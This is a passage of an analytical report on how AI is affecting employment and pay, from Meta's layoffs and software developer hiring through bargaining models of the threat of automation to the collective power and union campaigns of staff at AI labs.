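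These two announcements still matter because most companies that blamed AI had been in technology. Challenger told Dow Jones Newswires that insurers and consumer goods makers were now linking AI to long-term plans for organising work, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%*. The evidence would be stronger if such companies later produced as much as before with fewer staff.

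The count can also be too low, since a company that stops recruiting graduates because of AI has no job cuts to announce. The payroll data suggest that most of the adjustment happens this way.

### Meta's layoffs

Job cuts at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, show how hard it is to classify a single case. Meta announced 8,000 cuts in April 2026, according to People Matters' *Software job postings fall 12.3% as AI reshapes tech hiring in India*, and began dismissing people in May. The cuts covered about a tenth of its staff. CBS News describes them as part of a shift of investment towards AI. Meta did not immediately respond to CBS News' request for comment.

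Meta's cuts reached beyond programmers. Andrew Tran, a product designer who lost his job, told CBS News that he didn't think AI had directly replaced his role. One employee's opinion is weak evidence, and he may not know how the company planned to divide up his work. But his opinion fits the timing of the cuts, since Meta was already committed to spending far more on AI than on the people it dismissed.

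In January 2026 Meta had told investors to expect capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion that year, most of it on data centres and the equipment inside them. If each of the 8,000 jobs cost the company $400,000 a year, including shares and benefits, cutting them would save $3.2 billion a year, or 2 to 3% of that spending. The savings would pay for only a small part of Meta's investment in AI, though they might reassure shareholders who worry about its cost.

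AI could have contributed in both ways at once. If coding agents let a team of ten do the work of twelve, a company looking for savings would find it easier to cut two jobs. To tell how many of the 8,000 cuts were displacement, an outsider would need to know which teams shrank, whether they produced less afterwards and whether Meta later hired people to do the same work. The announcement doesn't include this information.

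### Software developers

*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports that the US had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. If AI were already causing a broad loss of skilled jobs, it should be most obvious in software, where agents are most capable and customers adopted them early. Output per developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% a year over the previous two decades. This acceleration is modest and rests on only three years of data, mostly from before coding agents were widely used.

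Crane and Soto (2026) reach a gloomier conclusion in *AI and Coder Employment*. Using national survey data, they find that employment growth in programming-heavy occupations has slowed sharply since ChatGPT appeared. Slower growth in the industries that employ coders doesn't explain this, which suggests that something affected the occupation itself.

The two findings can both be right, since slower growth is still growth. They also cover different jobs. Crane and Soto look at all jobs where programming is an important skill, while Bessen counts only developers and notes that the separate occupation of "computer programmer" has been declining for decades. Programmers mostly write code to someone else's specification, while developers also design the software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of programmers to fall by 7% between 2025 and 2035 and the number of developers to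 rise by 10%. Such long forecasts depend heavily on what AI will be able to do, but the contrast fits the fact that today's agents are good at writing code to a specification.

Demand for new developers is recovering from a deep slump. An index of software job postings from the recruitment site Indeed fell from a peak of 233.8 in 2022 to 61.1 in May 2025, then rose to 78.1 in October 2026. The fall followed a hiring boom during the pandemic, and much of it happened before AI could write more than short pieces of code. Postings have risen since May 2025 while AI has become much better at programming. If AI were simply replacing developers, we would expect postings to have fallen over that period.

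But employers mostly want experienced people. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026, according to UA.News' *US developer job openings rise nearly 15% despite AI*. International Business Times reports that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20% since 2024. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's data, employment has also fallen modestly among developers in their late twenties and early thirties, but grown among older ones.

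Narayanan and Kapoor think this record is enough to reject the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI reaches some level of ability. They divide work such as software development into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result, and argue that AI mainly compresses the execution. Since software has few legal barriers to AI, they expect most other professions to be better protected.

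Their account fits the evidence up to mid-2026, including the preference for senior staff, who make more of the decisions. It is less convincing as a forecast, because people who expect employment to fall suddenly once AI can also decide and deliver would predict the same healthy employment until then.

### Managers and the staff of AI companies

There is no obvious sign yet that managers have been harmed. In October 2026 the US had about 32 million people in management, business and financial occupations, and their unemployment rate was 2.1%, compared with 3.9% for all workers on the same basis. There is no figure for October 2025 because a government shutdown prevented the survey. The category is also broad, covering chief executives, accountants and restaurant managers, so a company could remove a layer of middle managers without changing the rate much, particularly if they found other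 work quickly.

The companies that build AI have been hiring fast. Anthropic's staff grew about 2.7-fold a year between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and OpenAI planned this year to double its workforce. Google doesn't publish a separate headcount for DeepMind.

Rapid growth is strong evidence that these companies have not begun to do without people, but total headcount can hide a change in who they hire. A lab that doubled its sales and support staff could still grow while recruiting fewer junior engineers. Counting newly hired researchers and engineers by experience level would better show whether AI research automation was reducing demand for them.

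### Has any occupation collapsed?

Under the test set out earlier, employment has collapsed if it falls by a third relative to the whole workforce within five years, or about 8% a year if the fall is steady. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for industries close to the five professions discussed earlier.

| Industry | Jobs in October 2025 | Jobs in October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
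| Computer systems design | 2,380,000 | 2,354,000 | −1.1% |
| Finance and insurance | 6,738,000 | 6,641,000 | −1.4% |
| Legal services | 1,228,000 | 1,251,000 | +1.9% |
| Management and technical consulting | 1,860,000 | 1,906,000 | +2.5% |
| Architecture and engineering | 1,737,000 | 1,787,000 | +2.9% |
| All jobs outside farming | 158,408,000 | 159,293,000 | +0.6% |

Computer systems design lost about 1.6 percentage points relative to all jobs. To be on course for a collapse, it would have to shrink nearly five times as fast, and finance about four times as fast. Software ranks near the bottom and engineering at the top, as one would expect if AI were responsible, but consulting doesn't fit that pattern, and one year of small changes could easily have other causes. The figures also count jobs by industry rather than occupation, so they include a law firm's receptionists and leave developers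 who work for banks out of the software total.

Young workers in exposed occupations are closer to the one-third threshold. If their 19% shortfall kept growing at its average rate since November 2022, it would reach about 25% after five years. That figure covers only one age group rather than a whole occupation.

The same figures suggest that hiring of young people in these jobs has not halved. People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were about 18 to 22 in November 2022, so most of them have started their careers since then. If employers had hired half as many throughout that period, and the share leaving had stayed the same, the group would be close to half its expected size. It is about four-fifths of its expected size. Because fewer people now leave, hiring has probably fallen by somewhat more than a fifth. A recent halving would take time to appear in these figures.

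Software developers may have met the hiring threshold before AI could do much of their work. Indeed's index of their job postings fell by 74% from its 2022 peak to May 2025. If the fall was steady, postings more than halved within two years, and they stayed low beyond the third year that the test requires. Postings aren't the same as hires, and part of the fall also occurred in other occupations. But if hires fell nearly as far, software development is the one occupation that passed a test for collapse, mainly because a pandemic boom ended and interest rates rose. It then began to recover as coding agents spread.

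Pay is nowhere near the threshold of a one-fifth fall within five years relative to other workers, or about 4% a year. In the year to October, average hourly pay rose by 3.1% across private employers, 3.0% in professional and business services, 3.2% in finance and 4.6% in the information industry, which includes software publishers. The very large sums that AI companies pay a few researchers make little difference to averages this broad. Hiring fewer low-paid juniors can also raise an average, but that could hardly hide a relative fall of 4% a year in all three industries.

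The employment and pay tests allow five years, and Anthropic released the first preview of Claude Code less than two years ago. Even on the sudden-fall path described earlier, employment would still be growing at this stage.

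## What the threat of replacement does to one worker's bargaining power

Pay can fall in a job that AI never takes over, because an employer that could use AI instead loses less when a worker refuses an offer. Economists often describe the outcome with a simple formula:

Pay = b + s × (y − b − f)

- **y** is the value of what the worker produces in a year.
- **b** is the worker's outside option, such as the salary another employer would pay.
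- **f** is the employer's outside option, which here means the profit from using AI instead.
- **s** is the worker's share of the gain from agreeing.

The part in brackets is the gain from agreeing, which is the worker's output minus what each side could get without the other. The worker receives b plus a share of this gain, and the employer receives f plus the rest. The table shows the result for a worker who produces 500 a year and splits the gain equally with the employer (s = 0.5). All amounts are in thousands of dollars.

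| Situation | f | b | Pay | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is no use for the job | 0 | 200 | 350 | 150 |
| AI could do the job, but less profitably | 150 | 200 | 275 | 225 |
| Other employers have the same AI and offer less | 150 | 150 | 250 | 250 |
| AI would be just as profitable as the worker | 300 | 200 | 200 | 300 |

When f rises from 0 to 150, the worker does the same work for $75,000 less. Pay drops by another $25,000 if other employers cut their offers too. No one has been dismissed in either case. When f reaches 300, the worker earns no more than the outside option would pay. If f rises any further, no salary would be acceptable to both sides, and the job ends.

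The formula can be rewritten as (1 − s) × b + s × (y − f), so pay depends on the gap between y and f. Suppose better models double the worker's output to 1,000 but also raise f from 150 to 650. The gap is still 350, so pay is still 275, and the employer keeps all the extra output. A worker gains from AI only if it adds more to what the worker and employer produce together than to what the employer could earn without the worker.

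The employer could replace the worker with a junior employee using AI, so f, what the employer would earn without the worker, can rise long before AI can do the whole job. If AI could do the whole job, f would equal y, the value of the worker's output, minus the cost of running the AI. The worker's pay could then not exceed that cost, which is the limit Restrepo derived.

A threat also has to be believable. If an employer would need six months to get an agent working and would get little output in the meantime, f is lower than a demonstration of the agent suggests. But workers may accept less because they overestimate what AI can do, and an employer has no reason to correct them.

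### Evidence from earlier automation

Two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco built this threat into a standard model of how workers and jobs find each other. In Leduc and Liu (2021), *Robots or Workers?*, the following happens every three months:

1. A firm with an unfilled job finds out what it would cost to automate it. If the cost is low enough, the firm installs a machine and withdraws the vacancy.
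2. Otherwise, the firm looks for a worker.
3. If it finds one, the two bargain over pay, and each side gets half of the gain from agreeing.
4. If they don't agree, the firm still has the vacancy and may be able to automate it later.

The chance to automate a job later makes a vacancy more valuable to the firm, so the firm can hold out for lower pay. It also encourages firms to create jobs, because a vacancy is worth something even if nobody suitable applies. In this model, the threat of automation can therefore hold down pay while employment grows.

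Leduc and Liu (2019), in *Are Workers Losing to Robots?*, fitted the model to US data on unemployment, vacancies, pay and productivity from 1985 to 2018. Workers' share of national income fell from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018. In their model, it would have been about 59.5% in 2018 if automation had stayed at its long-run average. Automation accounts for about half of the fall by this estimate, but that includes the effect of machines that firms installed, so the threat alone accounts for less.

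The size of the effect also depends heavily on the version of the model. Leduc and Liu measure how much vacancies per unemployed person swing compared with pay. Removing automation from the model made these relative swings about three-quarters smaller in the 2021 version, but only 36% smaller in the 2023 version, *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*. The later version also adds evidence from 15 industries. When computers became cheaper, vacancies rose more and unemployment fell more in industries that were easier to automate. This supports the prediction about job creation but doesn't test whether the threat of automation lowered anyone's pay.

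In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) uses a US household survey and an index of how easily machines could do each job. He finds that the threat of automation lowers wages even where firms haven't adopted the technology, and that the effect is larger where unions are stronger. This fits the formula, because a rise in f lowers wages more when workers have been getting a larger share of the gain. However, jobs that machines could do may also pay less for reasons the survey doesn't capture.

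The example has assumed that pay can fall. If a contract or a company pay scale keeps the worker's salary at 350, the employer earns 150 by keeping the worker and will switch to AI once f passes 150. With flexible pay, the job would have lasted until f reached 300. A worker who blocks a pay cut may therefore lose the job sooner.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) show in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that firms gain the most from automating jobs that pay large rents, meaning pay above what the worker could earn elsewhere. In US data from 1980 to 2016, automation pushed people out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their alternatives. The losses were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within each demographic group, so they fell most heavily on people with relatively good jobs for their background.

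These savings can be large for a firm but benefit the economy little. If a machine that costs 300 replaces a worker who earns 350 but could earn only 200 elsewhere, the firm saves 50, but the economy has spent 300 to free labour worth 200. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this effect cancelled out 60 to 90% of the productivity gains from automation over the period.

The study's definition of a rent excludes high pay for scarce skills, so the study doesn't show that firms will target AI researchers. A researcher who earns $2 million because three other labs would pay the same has a very good outside option and earns no rent. But replacing that researcher would still save a lab a lot of money.

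### When AI makes a worker more valuable

AI can also raise pay if it makes a worker's contribution more valuable. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, warn that AI could reduce the value of many people's expertise while increasing that of a few. They also think it could let more people with suitable training do skilled work.

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) reports some evidence of both effects. New recruits who listed generative AI skills on their professional profiles had starting pay about 8 to 9% higher than other recruits in the same occupation, firm and city. But where these skills became more common, starting pay tended to fall. Learning to use AI may therefore help one worker earn more than colleagues without raising pay for all of them. The comparison doesn't prove that the skills caused either effect, since better-paid people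 may be more likely to list them.

The largest gains have gone to people who build AI. OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025, and their average pay package was about $3.1 million, up from $1.47 million the year before, according to Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). About two-thirds of that pay was in shares. Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido* points out that the average covers sales and marketing staff as well as researchers, who probably earn much more.

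A few offers have been far larger. Meta reportedly offered Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's team building AI models, more than $200 million over several years, and he took the job. The claim that Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million is less certain. Sam Altman made that claim while trying to stop his own staff from leaving. Meta's side called it exaggerated, and Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved, said he hadn't received such a bonus, according to Segye Ilbo's *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다* (2026).

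Very few people have the experience these companies want. Segye Ilbo quotes a recruiter's estimate that only 1,000 to 2,000 people in the world can build a large general-purpose model and deploy it. In early 2025, Brookings' *Researchers United?* reported a technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people knew how to make a leading model. The two figures describe different levels of skill, and neither comes from a count.

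Competition for these people raises b. It can also push f below zero, because a lab whose best researcher joins a rival may end up worse off than if it had never employed that person. If f were −100 in the example, pay would be 400 instead of 350. Ning Mingliang (2026) similarly argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that labs base their offers on how much they would lose if a rival got the researcher.

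Ning calls the extra pay a "bottleneck premium", which goes to whoever holds the scarcest position and disappears when something else becomes scarce. High pay today is therefore poor evidence that researchers will keep their bargaining power. If a new model could choose good experiments, f would rise at every lab that had it. Those labs would then have less reason to outbid one another, so b would fall at the same time. Pay could drop quickly, especially since so much of it is in shares.

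### Has the threat already lowered pay?

If employers are already using the threat of AI to hold down pay, pay in exposed jobs should weaken before employment does. But in the ADP payroll records, base pay in these jobs hardly moved while employment of young workers fell. It looks more like pay is rigid and employers are hiring fewer people because they can't or won't pay them less.

Other data do show lower pay. In industries such as finance, information and professional services, Azar and colleagues compared jobs at the 90th percentile of exposure to AI with jobs at the 10th, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

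| Outcome | Change in highly exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones |
|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Advertised pay, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Share of workers moving directly to another job each year | −2.8 percentage points, or a fall of 29% |
| Employment | No detectable change |

By 2026 starting pay had fallen by about 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones. The estimated fall for senior positions, 1.8%, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. One would expect this pattern if AI can do more of a junior's work than of a senior's. People in exposed jobs had also become less likely to leave over low pay, so their employers could pay less without losing them.

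The starting-pay figures are partly estimates, which the data company Revelio builds from job adverts, visa applications and salaries that people report online. ADP's payroll records show no such pattern among young recruits, so the two studies conflict, though the ADP figures cover only base pay. The fall in median hourly pay comes from government data, but it shrinks to about a quarter of its size when Azar and colleagues drop the weights that make exposed and less exposed jobs more comparable.

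Torsten Slok of Apollo and his colleague Sania Edlich also found weaker pay growth without a fall in employment. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) reports that inflation-adjusted pay grew by 6.7 percentage points less in highly exposed occupations after 2023. But The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* reports that the gap was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and absent in the highest-paid quarter. If that is right, the threat has not yet lowered pay for most well-paid professionals.

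A study excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) finds that the pay gap between US workers with and without a degree shrank between 2022 and 2026. Exposure to AI accounts for roughly 28% of that change.

Using tax records, Chequer and colleagues found that pay at firms that adopted AI in 2021 and 2022 grew 2 to 3% more for the most exposed workers than for others at the same firm. Where the firm was shrinking, however, exposed workers lost about 5.5 to 7%. Most of this happened before employers had useful chatbots or agents, but it suggests that AI's effect on pay depends on whether the employer wants to grow.

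The evidence that workers exposed to AI have fewer other job options is stronger than the evidence on pay. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) finds that rates of finding and switching jobs have fallen more for highly exposed workers than for less exposed ones. Highly exposed workers' outside options have therefore probably weakened.

None of these studies measures f. Lower demand for the work that AI can do would reduce pay and job moves even if no employer used AI as a threat. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations apart. A better test would compare workers who have similar outside offers but differ in how easily their employers could replace them.

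### Knowledge as a bargaining tool

A worker who knows things that nobody has written down is harder to replace, which keeps f low. AI companies pay a great deal for this knowledge. Researchers in China call it a "recipe", according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. It includes how large to make a model, what mix of data to train it on and which tricks make the training work. One researcher at a large Chinese company said the minimum pay an ordinary researcher would accept had risen in a year from over 1 million yuan to over 2 million (roughly $280,000).

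A recipe loses value as it spreads. Researchers take it to other labs when they change jobs, and some candidates reveal it in interviews. Agents may further weaken researchers' control over it, because when an agent runs an experiment, the lab can keep a full record of what it tried and what failed instead of relying on a researcher's memory.

Employers can also record their workers and use the recordings to train AI. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) describes companies that train customer-service AI on the calls of their best agents, and software that learns to repeat an employee's steps by monitoring their screen. The paper cites a 2024 survey in which 75% of US firms said they collected data on workers through monitoring tools. Of those firms, 90% gave workers no way to opt out. Most collected the data to supervise staff, but they could use the same records to train AI.

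Cullen and colleagues model what happens when workers' recorded knowledge can train a replacement. A firm employs several people over two periods, and the knowledge they share in the first improves the firm's AI in the second. This gives the firm a better alternative to employing them, so it can pay them less. Workers who don't anticipate this share everything and earn less later. Those who do anticipate it withhold some of what they know, which immediately reduces output and leaves the firm with a worse AI. In some cases even the firm ends up worse off than if the AI had never existed, and it would do better to promise not to train on its workers' data.

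An experiment suggests that people are more likely to withhold records of their work when they know companies can use them to train AI. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises a March 2026 version of the paper, in which 971 people who take paid online surveys watched one of two videos about AI. One video explained that companies can train AI on records of people's work, including survey answers. The researchers then offered everyone $10 for the right to use their past answers. Forty-one percent of those who had seen the explanation refused, compared with 25% of the others.

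The participants gave up real money, which makes the result more convincing than answers to a hypothetical question. But refusing $10 is much easier than refusing an employer. Someone who stops documenting their work may look less productive, and may lose a promotion long before the knowledge they protected helps them in a negotiation.

### Selling knowledge alone or together

Most workers in the 2025 version of the study liked the idea of owning their work data, and 70% favoured a right to sell it individually. In the model, selling individually can leave workers worse off than if the AI didn't exist, because each sale weakens everyone else's bargaining position.

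Suppose 100 people do the job in the earlier example, and recordings of any one of them are enough to train an AI that raises f from 0 to 150. Everyone's pay then falls from 350 to 275. If the employer offers one worker an extra 100 a year for the recordings, that worker gains 25, while the other 99 lose about $7.4 million a year between them. The employer could probably offer less than 100. A worker who expects a colleague to sell expects to lose the 75 anyway, so they would be better off selling first, even for a much smaller payment.

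The workers would do better if the employer needed the whole group's consent. They would then ask for at least $7.5 million a year, which is all the employer would gain by paying them less, so a deal would make sense only if the AI also increased output. If it raised each person's output by 100, the two sides would have another $10 million a year to divide. Cullen and colleagues find that collective ownership leaves both workers and the firm better off than they would be without AI, and removes workers' reason to hide what they know.

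Under a broader proposal, which supporters call collective bargaining for information, people whose work trains AI would negotiate as a group over how companies use that work, even if the companies don't employ them. Writers and programmers whose work is already online could take part.

Cullen and colleagues' example makes collective bargaining look easier than it would be because it leaves out disagreements within the group, which could be serious. The best performers' recordings may be worth far more than anyone else's, and people close to retirement may prefer a payment now to better pay in ten years. If the rules allow private deals, the employer needs to win over only a few workers.

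Employers can also buy similar knowledge from outsiders through firms such as Mercor, and AI can learn software work by practising against automatic tests instead. A group of employees therefore has the most bargaining power when its knowledge is specific to the company, such as how the largest client likes to negotiate. Even then, the employer may already have some of this knowledge in years of emails and documents.

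The law gives workers only limited help. According to p4sc4l's *Whose knowledge is it*, European data-protection and human-rights laws constrain employers who capture staff expertise to train AI but don't clearly prohibit it. Workers would therefore need new legislation or a strong union contract to gain the right to refuse as a group. A group that used this right to hold out for too much could delay tools that would make legal advice or medical care cheaper for other people.

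Less ambitious proposals would not change who owns the data. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes requiring employers to tell staff how they use AI and to consult them, or even negotiate, before introducing it. With consultation, workers would at least learn about recordings before they had given their knowledge away, but an employer could go ahead despite their objections. Chequer and colleagues propose an insurance fund for workers, paid for by a tax of about 0.7% on profits and data sales. The fund would reduce the loss for people whose pay or jobs suffered, but it would not make them harder to replace.

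## The collective power of staff at AI companies

The collective power of staff at AI companies is their ability to harm their employer by jointly leaving, refusing work or slowing it down. It may win them things that none of them could win alone. Staff can also have influence through argument and publicity, which is a separate kind of power. Former researchers keep this second kind because they can still talk to journalists or regulators, though they can no longer strike.

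Joint action harms an employer more than the same number of separate departures. Under Greenblatt's formula for research pace, a lab that loses one of 1,000 equally productive researchers slows down by about 0.055%. A thousand times that is 55%, but if all 1,000 leave at once and AI can't carry on without them, research stops. A company can also replace one person from its usual applicants, but not several hundred in the same month.

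### Is staff power near its peak?

Lovely argues that AI researchers are unusually powerful now because companies can't train better models without them. He expects their power to end when AI can do all the research, though he doubted in May that this would happen in 2026. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that some Google DeepMind staff gave a similar reason for forming a union now, which is that they want one before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable.

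One way to assess the argument is to compare how fast a lab's research would go with and without its staff. The difference is how much a full walkout would slow the research. In the table, 1 is the pace before AI assistance, 1.7 is the rough figure for Anthropic derived earlier from METR's October estimate, and the other numbers are only illustrations.

| Stage | Pace with staff | Pace without staff | Cost of a walkout |
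|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI mostly assists people | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| AI does much of the research alone | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Full automation | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The last column shows how far a lab would fall behind an equally fast rival if its staff walked out for a month, measured in months of progress at the old pace. This loss grows as AI makes researchers more productive and shrinks as AI does more research without them. Staff therefore start to lose power once the pace of research without them grows faster than the pace with them, which could happen well before full automation.

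People at Anthropic told METR that AI seldom did research entirely on its own, so research without staff would probably still have been slow in October. That fits Lovely's view that staff have a great deal of power now. It doesn't show that their power is close to its peak, because it could keep growing for as long as AI needs people to direct it.

A walkout by researchers would also do little damage at first, since customers could keep using the existing models. A walkout by the engineers who keep those models running could do damage much sooner. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October, told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini, Google's main AI model, need continuous maintenance and that companies can't afford strikes.

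Staff at DeepMind's London office told Steinhorn that the company worries about people leaving and hasn't laid anyone off in years. They also said new recruits are hard to train because the technology changes so quickly. Union supporters have an interest in sounding indispensable, but the pay that labs offer leading researchers suggests that some of their colleagues are. A walkout by 500 people would do much more harm if it included the few who know how to train a leading model.

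### Will they act together?

Employees who join a strike take a personal risk, but all employees benefit if it succeeds, so each is tempted to let the others take the risk. High pay strengthens this temptation because AI staff have more to lose than most workers. Many also hold shares that could fall in value if a strike harmed the company. Someone with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if the price dropped by 5%.

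In the US, only 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations belong to a union, compared with about 10% elsewhere, according to Steinhorn. She reports growing interest in unions at Meta, Google and Microsoft as layoffs and monitoring of staff increase. But interest in a union doesn't always lead staff to vote for one. Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026) reports that 75.3% of voters at the British studios of Rockstar Games, which makes *Grand Theft Auto*, rejected a union in November 2026, on a turnout of 93.2%.

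Staff also disagree about what they want. Liguori said that most of her DeepMind colleagues opposed autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but that they disagreed much more about military use in general. Many accepted that Western countries need AI to defend themselves against Russia and China, according to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. A campaign against specific uses could therefore attract far more people than one against all military work.

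One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff put more trust in their founder's mission, though some were interested in organising over how the company is governed. This is an outsider's impression, but staff who believe their company must stay ahead for the world's sake would have a strong reason not to slow it down.

### What earlier campaigns achieved

AI staff have campaigned over military contracts, company leadership and the speed of AI development, with very different results.

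| Date | What staff wanted | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme | Thousands signed a petition, and some resigned | Google let the contract lapse in 2019 and pledged not to build AI for weapons |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board to resign and reinstate Sam Altman | More than 700 of about 770 staff threatened to leave | Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left |
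| April 2024 | Google to end Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel's government | Staff occupied parts of two offices | Google fired at least 28 people and kept the contract |
| Early 2026 | Google and OpenAI to refuse domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight | About 1,000 signed a joint letter | Both companies agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose |
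| April 2026 | Google to refuse classified military work | More than 600 signed a letter | Google signed the Pentagon deal anyway |
| July 2026 | The US government to support international work on pacing automated AI development | More than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a letter | Some executives later backed a slowdown, but no law had followed by early December |

The Maven campaign is the clearest case of staff changing a lab's commercial decision against its management's wishes. The project continued because the software company Palantir took over the work, as Lovely notes. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* says the military has reportedly since used Maven for targeting in the Iran war. Google removed its pledge from its website in February 2025, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. Staff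 at one company can therefore make a project slower or more expensive without preventing it.

OpenAI's staff had the most success in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. More than 90% of them signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had promised jobs to anyone who left, so they all had a good alternative at the same time. If they had gone, the board would have been running a company with almost no employees.

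However, the staff were supporting their chief executive rather than opposing management, and major investors wanted the same outcome. Many employees also expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which the crisis put at risk. The episode shows how much power AI staff have when nearly all of them agree, but it is poor evidence that they would use that power to restrain their employer, because here they used it to defeat a board whose job was to supervise the chief executive.

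The sit-ins of April 2024 took place at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google fired about 28 people that week and more later. The campaign group that supported the protesters puts the total at about 50, though HR News points out that the number is disputed. Google said it had dismissed only people directly involved in disrupting its buildings, while some of those dismissed said they had barely taken part. Some of the people fired complained to the US labour regulator, but no outcome is public.

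Signing the 2026 letters did not require anyone to withhold work. Just over 600 people signed the letter to Google's chief executive, roughly 0.3% of the approximately 190,000 employees in its group of companies. If they had all resigned, some research teams might have suffered badly, but management had little reason to expect mass resignations. Letters can still help people find out which colleagues agree with them. Lovely sees the failure of such tactics as one reason staff turned to a union.

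The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, addressed the US government rather than employers. The signatories wanted tools to let countries deliberately slow automated AI development. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* reports more than 1,200 signatories from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The letter may have made it easier for Amodei to call for a slowdown in September, but he could have done so without it.

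### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the Associated Press reported that the company accused them of a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

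The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company needs to protect some secrets, but a safety researcher may need to discuss some of those secrets with an outside evaluator. Even if OpenAI acted fairly, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell people outside the company, which would weaken their power to be heard.

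### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

The DeepMind campaign is the most serious attempt so far to turn staff complaints at a leading AI lab into lasting collective power. It began after Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The organisers especially object to Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. They want the company to end those contracts, restore the pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individual staff refuse projects on moral grounds.

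In a May 2026 ballot of Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind, 98% of those who voted supported seeking recognition. Recognition would require the company to negotiate with the union, which would represent a defined group of staff, including people who haven't joined. Only existing union members were balloted, so the 98% is weak evidence of support in the rest of the office. DeepMind told Fortune that there had been no vote to unionise.

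The CWU and a second union, Unite, then gave management ten working days to respond to their request. DeepMind refused voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described it as a request to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". Reuters reported that the offer opened a 20-working-day period for talks, which delayed any attempt to force recognition.

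In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the CWU welcomed the offer and predicted a formal ballot within months. According to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, DeepMind told staff by email that this could happen and that joining a union wouldn't affect how it treated them. At the time, a DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin was bringing a legal claim that the company had unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its work for Israel. Google disputed the claim.

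The talks didn't produce an agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said management had left the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as a box-ticking exercise. DeepMind said it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and acted in good faith throughout.

On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the independent tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. WIRED saw the application and said it covered about 1,000 people in product-focused roles. Steinhorn puts the number at 1,200 and describes the group as London staff, many of them in research and development. The difference may come from rounding, recent hiring or different definitions. British rules require the employer to give the CAC a list of everyone in the group, which should settle the number.

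According to the official guidance *Statutory Recognition*, the CAC accepts an application only if at least 10% of the group belong to the union, and it normally has ten working days to decide. It may extend that period. The two sides must then agree on who belongs in the group or let the CAC decide. On 1 December, Steinhorn said the ballot was still to come.

The law changed on 6 April 2026, and the unions now need only a majority of the votes cast to win (*New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, 2026). If the group has 1,200 people and half of them vote, 301 votes are enough. Under the old rules, the unions would also have needed the support of 40% of the whole group, or 480 votes. The organisers still hope that more than half of the office will vote, because a union with 301 known supporters would have trouble threatening a strike.

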